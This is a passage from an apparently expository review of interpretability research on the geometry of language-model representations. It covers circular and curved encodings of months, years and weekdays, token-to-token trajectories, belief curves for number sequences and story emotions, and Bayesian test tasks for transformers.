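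The bends may also be useful, because much of what a later layer does to an activation is linear. If the years lay on a short, simple arc, a linear map could recover the year but little else. A curve that bends through more dimensions lets linear maps recover many other functions of the year, such as whether it falls in the 1940s. This would explain why a model might benefit from curved representations, but not how training on text produces a ring with March next to April.

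### From word counts to sine waves

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the ring from a simple statistic of text, how often pairs of words appear near each other. For two words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding them together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate frequencies. The theory uses a quantity M, which is close to log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ). The logarithm is zero if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

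Word-embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector, learn from these pair counts alone. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that the learned vectors come from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Each coordinate of the learned vectors is one eigenvector multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Finding the shape of the months therefore requires the eigenvectors of a 12-by-12 table.

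The central assumption is a symmetry: M depends only on the gap between two months, so that January and March are related as strongly as June and August. Call this value C(d) for a gap of d months, counted around the year. Now take a wave that goes through k full cycles in a year and has the value cos(2πkj/12) in month j. Multiplying it by the table gives, for month i,

Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12), where λₖ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

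We can check this by replacing j with i − d and expanding the cosine of the difference. The terms that contain sin(2πkd/12) cancel because C is the same for a gap of d months forwards or back. Multiplying the wave by the table therefore only rescales it, so the wave is an eigenvector. The matching sine wave is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue λₖ. When k is 1, the cosine and sine give each month two coordinates, which place the months on a circle in calendar order.

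C determines how prominent each wave is. Suppose C is 1 for a month with itself and halves with every month of separation. The pair of waves with one cycle per year then accounts for 44 per cent of the variance between the months, the pair with two cycles for 22 per cent, and the pair with three for 13 per cent. A plot of the top two components shows a perfect circle, although more than half of the variance lies in faster waves. Those waves make the ring ripple in the remaining dimensions, as Mistral 7B's rings do.

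Years don't wrap around, so the waves no longer fit into the range a whole number of times, and the mathematics at the two ends is harder. Karkada and colleagues also solve this case for co-occurrence that fades exponentially with distance. The first component rises from one end of the range of years to the other and the next is U-shaped, so plotting them against each other gives a horseshoe. Faster waves again add ripples. The solution also explains why linear probes recover dates so easily, since a sum of a few slow waves can approximate a straight line.

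The researchers tested the theory on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. They measured how fast co-occurrence fades with distance, calculated the expected curves and compared them with actual word embeddings and with activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The curves for months and for the years 1700 to 2020 matched well in both. In the word embeddings, the curve of years departed from the prediction with kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss the wars that the symmetry between years breaks down. "May" was also out of place among the months in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. Gemma placed it correctly, since it can use context to tell the month from the verb.

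In another test, the researchers reset the number of times each pair of months appeared together to the level expected by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle, in the right order, so the ring doesn't depend only on those counts. The order also comes from other words that are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the ring, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

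The proof covers only models with one fixed vector per word. For transformers, the evidence is that the predicted curves match the observed ones. The number helix also can't be explained by the closeness of numbers alone. If co-occurrence simply faded as two numbers got further apart, waves with shorter periods would be steadily weaker, with no peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Those peaks presumably come from decimal notation and the ways people use it. They can't come from shared digits in the inputs, because GPT-J receives each of these numbers as a single token.

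### A ring planted in ordinary text

A match between word counts and curves is still a correlation, and researchers can't change the order of the calendar to test whether the ring changes too. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by inventing a concept and writing its order into the training text. The experiment also tests whether a model tracks beliefs about a hidden variable when the surrounding text looks like English.

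The text came from a teacher model, Gemma-2-2B. Jerpelea chose eight unrelated, nearly perpendicular directions from a sparse autoencoder for one of the teacher's middle layers. These directions didn't become active together in ordinary text. At every token, Jerpelea steered the teacher along one of the eight, depending on a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring. The state stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours, so each state lasted 20 tokens on average. Each token carried only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state (a nat is a unit of information), while picking out one of eight equally likely states takes 2.08 nats.

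Jerpelea then trained a student transformer with 110 million parameters from scratch on only the text of 400,000 of these documents, about 102 million tokens. Two more students served as controls. One learned from text that the same teacher produced without steering. The other learned from text steered along the same eight directions, with the same 0.95 chance of staying in a state, but each move was equally likely to go to any of the other seven states. Tracking the state was just as useful for this uniform-jump control, but the moves between states had no ring structure for it to learn.

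The experiment recomputed the teacher's internal state from the visible text at each token, so past steering could affect later tokens only through that text. This made it possible to calculate an ideal observer's beliefs exactly, using the same update formula as for the small artificial processes. On new documents, a linear probe on the student's best layer predicted those beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The state the probe rated most likely was the true one 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ideal observer.

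The uniform-jump control reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Familiarity with the eight states is therefore enough to produce most of the fit, since after enough tokens in one state the evidence alone identifies it. The remaining 0.08 could reflect knowledge of the ring. This difference disappeared when Jerpelea looked only at tokens before a document's first change of state, where knowing which moves are possible helps little, as would be expected if the student's advantage comes from the transitions.

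To test whether the eight states themselves formed a ring, Jerpelea first averaged the student's activations over all tokens in each state. In layers 9 to 11, the eight averages formed a ring in exactly the planted order, but mixing between neighboring states would produce such a ring by itself. Just after a move from state 2 to state 3, for example, the activations still carry traces of state 2. The average for state 3 therefore contains a little of states 2 and 4, the only states that can come before it. When Jerpelea used only tokens before the first change of state, the ring disappeared from the top two principal components.

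A weaker ring remained in other directions. Jerpelea fitted a circle to the eight averages in the planted order, and it explained 38 per cent of the variance between them in layer 11. Eight items can go round a ring in 2,520 different orders, and the true order gave the best fit. In both controls, it ranked near the middle. The ring is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is faint. The mean share of variance explained across all possible orders is always two-sevenths, or 29 per cent, so the true order explains only 9 percentage points more than a typical wrong one.

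The comparison with the uniform-jump control is good evidence that the order of states in the training text caused the ring. The result also fits the theory of Karkada and colleagues, because the words that state 3 favours tend to appear in this text near the words that states 2 and 4 favour. The evidence that the ring is concept geometry rather than belief geometry is weaker. While the state is 3, a student that has learned the transitions should assign some probability to states 2 and 4, in case the state has just changed. Even if the student represented the eight states at equal distances and encoded only its current belief, the averages would therefore form a faint ring. Leaving out later tokens doesn't solve this, because the student can't rule out a change even before one has happened.

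### Are the shapes artefacts?

The method of analysis can also produce curves. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Maxwell Shinn's finding, from neuroscience, that PCA can produce "phantom oscillations". These are waves that appear in the components of smoothly varying data even when the data contain no oscillation. A random walk through a high-dimensional space can produce the familiar horseshoe. This happens because, as in the derivation for months, the components are approximately waves if the similarity of two points depends mainly on the gap between them.

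A horseshoe of years in a PCA plot therefore shows only that neighbouring years have similar activations, and the ripples aren't evidence of a cycle in history. But the years do lie on a bent curve, because PCA only rotates the data and drops some dimensions. Smoothness alone doesn't explain the ring of months, because it would bend them into a horseshoe without bringing December round to January. The order of the months around the ring is also a finding, since PCA isn't given that order and twelve points can be arranged in a ring in almost 20 million ways.

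A method that is given the order needs a stricter control. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to numbers in a random order, the resulting helix no longer captured information that the model used for addition. Numbers left out of the original fit also lay in their expected positions on the original helix. Jerpelea's comparison with every other possible order serves the same purpose.

It was also unclear whether the arcs between the seven averages on the weekday ring mean anything, since a spline (a smooth curve through given points) would draw them either way. Engels and colleagues had found a hint that they do. In Mistral 7B, "very early" on a given day shifted the activation towards the previous day, and "very late" shifted it towards the next. *Spokes, not a Ring* finds the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring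 days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Almost all (99.8 per cent) of the variation due to clock time lay outside the plane of the ring.

Uncertainty between two days didn't produce activations along the arcs either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days. When the sentence favoured neither day, the activation moved 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre, not to the midpoint between the two days.

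In natural text, the evidence favours seven separate weekday states arranged in a circle. Across nearly 33,000 web excerpts that ended in a weekday, the points for a single day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days, so the arcs between days at first seemed full. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six weekdays and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 and seven separate clusters appeared, because the preceding text had moved all seven days together without moving Monday closer to Tuesday. This result needn't hold for temperatures or dates.

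*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* raises a broader objection, which concerns the whole vocabulary instead of one family of words. It counts the tokens within a given distance of a chosen token. On a flat sheet this number grows with the square of the distance, and on a k-dimensional manifold it grows with the k-th power, as long as the distance is small compared with any bends. A sudden change in the rate of growth means the set of tokens is either sharply curved near the chosen token or not a manifold there. GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B all had tokens with such changes. Many of these tokens were word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word.

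This counts against the idea that everything a model represents lies on one smooth surface, but not against the weekday ring, since a few families of words can form neat curves inside an irregular vocabulary. Mabrok exempts the raw token vectors, but later activations aren't necessarily smooth just because they have low dimension. A tangle of branching threads, for example, is one-dimensional but isn't a manifold where the threads branch. The study of token vectors also includes a proof that, under certain conditions on the lengths of the prompt and the response, typical transformers carry the irregularities through to their output. To settle the matter, someone would have to run the same kind of test on activations from later layers.

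### Recovering curves from their fragments

All the shapes found so far involve concepts that people could easily think of. Unexpected ones are harder to find because sparse autoencoders tend to break curves up. Their training penalizes each direction they use to describe a point. Two directions are enough to span the plane of a circle, but most points on the circle would then need both. With many directions spread around the circle, the autoencoder can use fewer for each point. Modell and colleagues conjecture that this explains much of feature splitting, where one concept appears in the autoencoder's dictionary as many narrow features.

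Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* examines this effect using autoencoders trained on artificial data containing known shapes, such as spheres and doughnuts. Some autoencoders gave every point its own feature, while others described the whole shape with a few shared features that served as coordinates, depending on how many directions they used to rebuild each point. Autoencoders trained on real models fell in between, with features that covered overlapping stretches of a curve. On a temperature curve, a feature automatically labeled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at one end, and a feature for extreme heat was active at the other. As with the rhyme curve, neither label described the whole scale.

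Researchers can reassemble a curve from its fragments because the fragments are related to each other. Engels and colleagues grouped features that pointed in similar directions. Goodfire records which features are active on which inputs, groups those whose activity is statistically related, and examines the space each group spans. This method recovered curves in Llama 3.1 8B that nobody had specified in advance. Goodfire doubts that reassembling curves is the most efficient approach and is developing autoencoders meant to find manifolds directly.

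A researcher who already has a concept in mind can skip the autoencoder. An ordinary linear probe for time tests whether the activations predict the year. The method in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) instead finds the functions of the year that the activations predict best, with a penalty on functions that fluctuate too much. These functions become the coordinates of the curve, and a second regression finds the direction in activation space for each one.

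Modell tried this on Llama 2-7B with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The inputs were titles and creators, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", so information about the date had to come from the model's training. In layer 16, the probe found a winding curve on which linear maps can roughly separate the decades. The activations represented some functions of the date more precisely than the date itself. For 17,381 places in the United States, the same method found a curved sheet on which linear maps can pick out many states.

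This answers the worry about splines better than the weekday ring can. The dates are spread over 70 years instead of grouped into seven averages, and Modell measured how well each coordinate predicted works the probe had not seen. Adding vectors that trace the curve also changed the release years the model gave. However, the method assumes that a work's date is independent of everything else about it, which is a weakness because genre and style both change over the decades. Part of the curve may describe them rather than time.

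## How does the model's state move, from layer to layer and from word to word?

The curve of release dates in Llama 2-7B shows where the activations for different works lie, but each work was a separate input, so nothing moved along the curve. To study movement, researchers need to follow the activations from layer to layer or from token to token.

### Up through the layers

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, treated a transformer's layers as moments in time and each text as a particle. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of chunks of 50 tokens and ran each one through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and activations of 1,024 numbers. They recorded the last token's activation after each layer, which gave each chunk a path of 24 points. The paths formed a tight bundle instead of spreading through the 1,024-dimensional space.

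To see how many dimensions the bundle needs, they found the main directions in which the activations vary at each layer, much as PCA does. They then removed everything outside the first 256 directions after every layer. The resulting predictions differed from the originals about a tenth as much as predictions for unrelated texts differ from each other. The main directions rotate slightly with each layer, and across all the layers they span all 1,024 dimensions.

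This turning is the basis for the paper's claim that the paths cluster on a low-dimensional, non-Euclidean manifold. At any single layer, the deletion test establishes only a flat subspace of 256 dimensions. This is compatible with Mabrok's much lower estimate for the smallest GPT-2, because a low-dimensional surface can curve through many more dimensions than it has.

The paper then fits an equation to the bundle. If x(t) is a text's activation after layer t, its activation τ layers later is

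x(t + τ) = R(t + τ) Λ(t, τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t, τ)

Here R(t)ᵀ rewrites the activation in terms of layer t's main directions. Λ stretches each coordinate by as much as the whole cloud has widened in that direction, and R(t + τ) rotates the result to match the later layer's directions. The last term, w, is random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.64e^(0.18(t + τ)) in each coordinate, so the variance grows by about 20 per cent per layer. The noise stands for whatever the rotation and stretching leave out, since nothing in the transformer itself is random here. By interpolating between layers, the researchers turned this into a Langevin equation, which physicists use for a particle that drifts with a current while random collisions knock it about.

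Simulations that started from the real activations at layer 12 closely reproduced the clouds at the next four layers. A linear classifier could tell extrapolated activations from real ones with an accuracy of only 46 to 61 per cent, where guessing gives 50. But this test is easier than it looks, because the rotation and the stretch come from the real cloud at the later layer, so the extrapolated cloud is guaranteed to have the right width in every direction. The size of the error also depends only on the later layer, so a forecast of layer 20 from layer 19 is about as far off as one from layer 5. The equation therefore seems to capture the drift of the bundle much better than the route of any single text. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that a text's meaning lies in how it deviates from the shared path.

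Their controls support this reading. Strings of random tokens followed a path similar to that of real text, although a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. Most of the shared path must therefore come from how the trained network processes any input. The path also depends on training. In a network with random weights, the paths were straight and nearly parallel, and the equation no longer fitted. When the researchers reset only layers 13 to 24, the paths stopped advancing after layer 12 and only spread out.

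Llama 2 7B followed the same pattern. Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models did too, except at the last layer, where the network forms its prediction. There the error was much larger than the equation predicts. All the models also deviated from the equation in the first few layers, where tokens enter the network.

### Do sentences follow straight paths?

Only the walk from token to token can show how a model responds to new evidence. An early study of its shape was Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*. Research on vision had suggested that the brain re-encodes the frames of a natural video so that they follow a straighter path, which makes the next frame easier to extrapolate. Hosseini and Fedorenko asked whether language models do the same with words. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations of successive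 tokens at one layer, the steps between them are vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the curvature is the angle between one step and the next:

cₖ = arccos(vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (|vₖ| |vₖ₊₁|))

An angle of 0 means a straight line. In a space of many dimensions, a random walk with independent steps has an average angle of about 90 degrees. A series of unrelated points averages about 120 degrees, because a step out to an unusual position is usually followed by a step back.

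In GPT-2 XL, the average angle over 8,408 sentences fell by about ten degrees from the first layer to the middle ones. For individual sentences it was still roughly 100 to 130 degrees, so the paths straightened only partly. On average, they started out resembling unrelated points and became slightly more like a random walk.

The change appears to be related to prediction. An untrained copy of the model didn't show it, and larger models showed more of it. When GPT-2 XL continued a sentence from its first three tokens, always choosing the most likely next token, the path was straighter than for the human continuation. Sentences with more surprising words had larger angles. But Hosseini and Fedorenko didn't test for causation, and they point out that the paths might straighten only because the context of a sentence changes slowly, without the model extrapolating.

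A follow-up paper, *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026), examined how straightness changes within a prompt. The researchers placed 36 common words on a 6-by-6 grid, gave Gemma-2-27B the words along a random walk of up to 1,024 tokens, and measured the path for a new five-word walk at the end. This path was straighter after a long prompt than after a short one, and the model also gave higher scores to words that neighbour the current word on the grid. The two effects grew together over five prompt lengths (correlation 0.99). In a harder version, each of 16 hidden places could produce any of four words. The path became straighter even for pairs of words that had never followed each other in the prompt, so the model was not just repeating pairs it had seen.

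The pattern did not hold when the prompt was a list of questions and answers, such as countries and their capitals. The path through the fixed formatting before each answer became straighter with every example, but the path through the answers did not. With riddles, the path through the answers became less straight. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different methods for different tasks, and that only some of these methods straighten the path.

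*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) reports that in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, sharper recent bends in the path of activations went with higher entropy in the next-token prediction. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, which is about 2 per cent of the variance. To test for a causal effect, the researchers shifted single activations by a fifth of the distance to the next token's activation. When the shift lay in the plane of the two most recent steps, bending the path more tended to raise the entropy. Shifts in random directions, or in the directions along which activations vary most, had no reliable effect of this kind. These experiments show that the directions of recent movement affect the prediction, but they are less conclusive about the angle, because a shift within that plane also changes the state's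 distance from the preceding activations.

Other measurements are also evidence against smooth movement. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) finds that, at the layer most relevant to prediction, the direction of one step hardly carries over to the next, and it describes each word as "effectively a fresh computation". The steps also vary in size. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* reports that, in natural stories, the largest steps come just after the end of a sentence, while the path briefly straightens at the boundary itself.

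Some of this jerkiness is unavoidable, since each activation also represents the current word, and neighbouring words often have little in common. If the state moves smoothly along a manifold, it must do so in a few directions while the rest of the activation changes abruptly. Researchers can reduce this effect by comparing only tokens of the same kind, such as commas or the ends of sentences.

### A curve for the mean and a curve for the spread

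In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B comma-separated lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution and rounded, such as "533,460,689,432". The model has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, so its probabilities for the next number form a histogram that researchers can compare directly with that distribution. After about 100 numbers, the histogram was close to it. A hundred numbers are too few to trace a clear bell curve, so the model seems to be biased towards normal distributions from the start.

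For lists with a standard deviation of 100 and nine different means from 300 to 700, the activations at the commas lay along a smooth curve in order of the mean. Lists with a mean of 500 and standard deviations from 20 to 200 gave a second curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. Other Llama models and models from the OLMo and LFM families have similar curves.

The paper treats a position on these curves as the model's belief about the source, but the spread of a prediction isn't the same as uncertainty about the source. After seeing 1,000 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an ideal observer knows the mean to within about 3, but the next number still has a standard deviation of about 100. Position on the second curve therefore mostly reflects how variable the source is. Strictly, a belief state would be a distribution over possible means and spreads, and the curves order only the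 predictions that follow from it.

To test what later layers could read from the activations, the researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to identify which of the nine means a list had. Accuracy on new activations was 87 per cent at layer 0 and 99 per cent at layer 15, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. A comma's embedding contains no information about the preceding numbers, so attention in the first layer must already have gathered most of the information the probe uses.

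The probe's directions are better evidence than its accuracy of whether the activations lie on a curve or a straight line, since accuracy can be high in either case. The paper treats the directions as a "linear field probe", which has a separate direction Ψ(μ) for each value μ of the mean. The product x · Ψ(μ) measures how well the activation x fits that value. Directions for neighbouring means were similar, but a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 got steadily worse on pairs further along the curve. No single direction for "larger mean" works everywhere, as we would expect if the curve bends.

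The bend also affects steering. Suppose we want to change the model's prediction from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. The usual method is to take the average activations for 300 and 700 and add half the difference between them. This moved the output's mean to 500, but it also made the standard deviation much larger than the intended 100. Following a spline through the average activations for the means in between kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. Steering with the gradually changing probe directions also kept the spread steady, but only between 300 and 500.

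Sarfati and colleagues take the wide output as a sign that straight-line steering pushes the state off the manifold. But the wide output may still be meaningful, because the midpoint of the straight line might represent uncertainty between 300 and 700, just as a point inside the weekday circle could represent uncertainty between Monday and Thursday. An even mixture of two sources with means of 300 and 700 also has a mean of 500, and its standard deviation is √(100² + 200²) = 224. If the midpoint represents such a mixture, the output there should have two peaks instead of one broad one.

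The two curves are part of a larger sheet that covers all combinations of mean and spread. Adding a shift along one curve to a shift along the other did not accurately predict positions on this sheet. The mean and the spread evidently interact, so separate maps of the two aren't enough to steer both.

### The mood of a story

Stories have no known posterior to compare with, so Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used the model's own ratings as the standard in *Stories in Space*, the full study behind Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*. After each sentence of a short synthetic story, they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly the story so far conveyed happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each.

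In one story, a boy named Samuel falls down a dark hole, finds a group of frightened creatures trapped in a cave, and frees them. The happiness rating drops when Samuel falls, the sadness rating rises at the cave, and both changes reverse after the rescue.

Linear probes at layer 9 predicted these ratings for new stories from the activation at the end of each sentence. The prompts did not ask about emotions, so the activations contain this information before anyone asks for it. The typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was also 0.09 for six genres, and 0.11 for six arbitrary concepts that included animals and magic. Since the probes worked nearly as well for the arbitrary concepts, their success is not evidence that the concepts share a common space.

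An average rating is also a poor measure of belief. A sadness score of 5 could mean that the model gives nearly all its probability to "moderately sad" or splits it between 0 and 10. A path of average ratings can show how a story's apparent mood changes, but not how uncertain the model is about that mood.

To compare the geometry of the ratings and the activations, the researchers reduced each to a low-dimensional map. For each concept, they averaged the positions of the sentences that scored highest, then measured the distances between the six averages. Distances in the two maps correlated at 0.92 for emotions, 0.89 for genres and 0.71 for the arbitrary concepts. The distances between emotions also closely matched human judgements of how pleasant and how energetic each emotion is.

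These correlations are high, but each is based on only 15 distances between six concepts. Arbitrary concepts also reach 0.71, so about that much agreement can be expected without a shared conceptual space. Concepts that often occur in the same stories tend to be close in both maps, and in this collection stories with animals often involve magic. The difference between 0.71 and 0.92 is better evidence for a structured space of emotions than the 0.92 alone.

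The maps can also mislead. Goodfire made its published map of emotions with UMAP, which finds which points are close neighbours in the original space and then looks for a layout in few dimensions that keeps them together. Such a layout can make uneven data look like a smooth band, and long distances in it are unreliable. The picture of Samuel's story as a smooth path from a happy region to a sad one and back depends on this kind of map, and so do the correlations between distances. The probe errors and the effects of steering on the ratings don't depend on it.

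Another problem is that the activations also encode how far along the story is, as a PCA plot shows. The state would therefore move from sentence to sentence even in a story whose mood never changed.

The steering experiments added a fixed vector to the activations. A vector taken from a linear probe had little lasting effect when the researchers added it at one layer, because later layers cancelled it, but worked when they added it across seven layers. A vector calculated as the difference between the average activations for examples high and low in a concept worked at a single layer. Steering often affected related concepts. For instance, steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness.

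Distances in the map of ratings partly predicted these side effects for emotions (a correlation of 0.65) and genres (0.42), but not for the arbitrary concepts. This is evidence that the emotions are related inside the model and not only in the map. But all the steering followed straight lines, so the results aren't evidence that the model moves along a curved surface. The study also measured effects only on explicit ratings, not on how the model would continue the story.

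### When the evidence changes abruptly

Sarfati and colleagues used lists of numbers to create a much sharper change than a story's shift in mood, which usually takes several sentences. The first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. The mean then jumped to 700, while the standard deviation stayed the same. The mean of the model's predictions soon settled near 700, but their spread first grew well beyond 100 and took about 300 tokens to come back down.

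The paper compares this with an ideal observer that assumes the source never changes. After n new numbers, such an observer predicts

mean = (300 × 1000 + 700n) / (1000 + n)

standard deviation = √(100² + 400² × 1000n / (1000 + n)²)

After 300 new numbers, the observer's mean has reached only 392, and its standard deviation is 196. After 1,000, they are 500 and 224. Llama adapts far faster, but this doesn't make it better than ideal, because the observer's central assumption is false for this text.

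An observer that allowed for changes would do much better. A number near 700 is four standard deviations from the old mean, so this observer would detect the switch within a few numbers and could then ignore everything before it. After 20 new numbers, or 40 tokens with the commas, its standard deviation would be back to about 108. Llama's spread recovers slowly by comparison. *The Shape of Beliefs* doesn't include such a comparison, but *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) uses one for a different task. Its baseline tracks the probability of each possible change time and averages the corresponding predictions. Transformers trained on sequences containing a change learned to do this averaging, so Llama's slow recovery is not due to a limit of the architecture.

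When a list alternated between the two means every 1,000 numbers, Llama's later transitions were also quicker and more direct. The paper suggests that the model had begun to learn the pattern of switching. A simpler possibility is that attention could draw on earlier blocks with the same mean, which weren't available at the first switch.

The state leaves the curve during the transition from 300 to 700. Every point on the curve corresponds to a standard deviation of about 100, and the output is much wider than that, so the state can't be sliding along it. This happens on ordinary input, without any steering, so a wide output is weak evidence that a steered state is unnatural.

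During the transition, the state might stay on the larger sheet of means and spreads. Its activations should then match those for a steady list with the same mean and the same large spread. Alternatively, the model might represent two candidate sources at once, which would put the state off the sheet. Sarfati and colleagues plot the transition in activation space but don't compare it with steady lists in this way, so their experiment can't show whether the state moves across the sheet or leaves it.

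## Does the same geometry serve in different contexts?

Llama's curves for means and spreads came from one kind of prompt, lists of numbers, but the manifold account is about text in general. All text might share one manifold, a model might have a repertoire of separate manifolds and use whichever suits the prompt, or it might build a new shape for each prompt from the relations in that prompt. Agarwal and colleagues propose a repertoire in the last of three linked papers, published in December 2025 and since revised.

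### Wind tunnels

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), the first of the three papers, introduces the "Bayesian wind tunnels", which are tasks with known posteriors and too many possible cases to memorise. In the bijection task, each sequence uses a hidden, random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. A transformer sees the pairs one at a time and predicts the output for each new input. No output occurs twice, so the ideal prediction gives equal probability to every output that hasn't appeared yet. There are 21 − k of these for the kth pair, so the entropy of the ideal prediction is log₂(21 − k) bits. It falls from 4.32 bits at the start to 3.32 after ten pairs.

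A transformer with 2.7 million parameters matched this entropy to within 0.003 bits on average. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, came within 0.009 bits, so the task is not very demanding. The network only has to keep track of which outputs have appeared.

In the harder task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. A header encodes that hidden Markov model's probabilities, and the transformer has to update its beliefs from the symbols that follow. Its average error was 0.000075 bits over the training length of 20 symbols. The error grew to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 at 50, with no jump at the training length. In a separate comparison of architectures, a transformer of almost the same size that the researchers hadn't tuned for the task had a larger but still small error of 0.049 bits.

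The researchers applied PCA to the bijection model's attention outputs to find the geometry behind these predictions. Late in training, the points lay along a smooth curve in order of entropy. But in this task the entropy for a new input depends only on how many pairs have come before, so the points are also in order of position in the sequence, and the plot can't separate the two. The curve also leaves out which outputs remain, though the model must represent this somewhere to predict.

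The comparison of architectures also suggests that a thin curve is not a reliable sign of good inference. Mamba, a network that carries a running state forward instead of using attention, had an error of 0.024 bits on the Markov task, half that of the transformer in the same comparison. Its activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state, and the first principal component explained 22 per cent of their variance. The LSTM's activations were almost one-dimensional, with 92 per cent of the variance on one component, but they had almost no relation to the entropy, and the network's error was 0.41 bits.

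The companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derives how training changes a single attention head. Let αᵢⱼ be the share of attention that token i gives to token j, sᵢⱼ the score that determines this share, and vⱼ the value vector that token j supplies. Let uᵢ be the direction in which the head's output at token i would increase the loss fastest. With a learning rate η, gradient descent makes the changes

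Δsᵢⱼ = −η αᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ − Σₖ αᵢₖ uᵢ · vₖ)

Δvⱼ = −η Σᵢ αᵢⱼ uᵢ

Attention shifts towards tokens whose value vectors reduce the loss more than average, and each value vector moves to reduce the errors of the tokens that attend to it. These changes reinforce each other, so the value vectors specialise. The paper compares this to expectation-maximisation, a standard method for sorting data into clusters, but presents the comparison as an interpretation, not a proof. The equations explain why value vectors specialise, but they don't imply that the result must be a smooth curve that tracks uncertainty. The evidence for such a curve comes from small simulations.

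### One domain at a time

No exact posterior exists for ordinary text, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the same shapes in production models instead. They recorded the last layer's value vectors at the end of 75 prompts that mixed several subjects, then did the same for prompts about mathematics alone. They expected a single domain to involve a single kind of inference, so that the vectors would vary in fewer directions. The table gives the percentage of variance that the first two principal components explained.

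| Model | Mixed prompts | Mathematics only |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Pythia-12B | about 19 | about 90 |
| Mistral-7B | 15–20 | about 80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.4 | 73.6 |
| Phi-2 | 60.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.8 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 20.4 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 14.1 | 39.1 |

The paper's headline figures are about 15 to 99 per cent for mixed prompts and 70 to 95 per cent for a single domain. But five of the nine models in the table are below 70 per cent on mathematics, and Pythia-410M and Phi-2 hardly changed. Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. For example, it gives Phi-2's share on mixed prompts as 34 per cent elsewhere.

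Some narrowing would happen anyway, because prompts about mathematics share vocabulary and sentence patterns. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate this effect from a change in inference. The narrower sets of values also didn't track uncertainty any better. The absolute correlation between the first component and next-token entropy (signs are arbitrary in PCA) fell from 0.59 on mixed prompts to 0.51 on mathematics in Llama-3.2-1B, from 0.34 to 0.16 in Phi-2, and from 0.32 to 0.14 in Pythia-410M.

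Agarwal and colleagues conclude that transformers hold "a repertoire of Bayesian manifolds" and that the prompt determines which one is active. The table doesn't test this, because they ran PCA separately on each set of prompts. If one manifold served every context, the axis found on mathematics prompts should also order code prompts by entropy, whereas if there were a repertoire, that axis should fail on code and code should have its own.

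### Movement along an uncertainty axis

The researchers tested whether evidence moves the state by giving models zero to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", followed by a word to classify. They compared the models with an ideal observer that estimates how often the labels are positive. In four of the five models, the average position on the first component shifted as examples accumulated. The correlation between position and the number of examples ranged from 0.32 in Llama-3.2-1B to 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B. Position also correlated with the ideal observer's entropy, at about 0.65 to 0.80.

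The exception was DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose attention compresses the information it passes between tokens. Its value vectors had narrowed on mathematics like those of most other models, but both of its correlations were close to zero, so a model can have the geometry without the movement along it.

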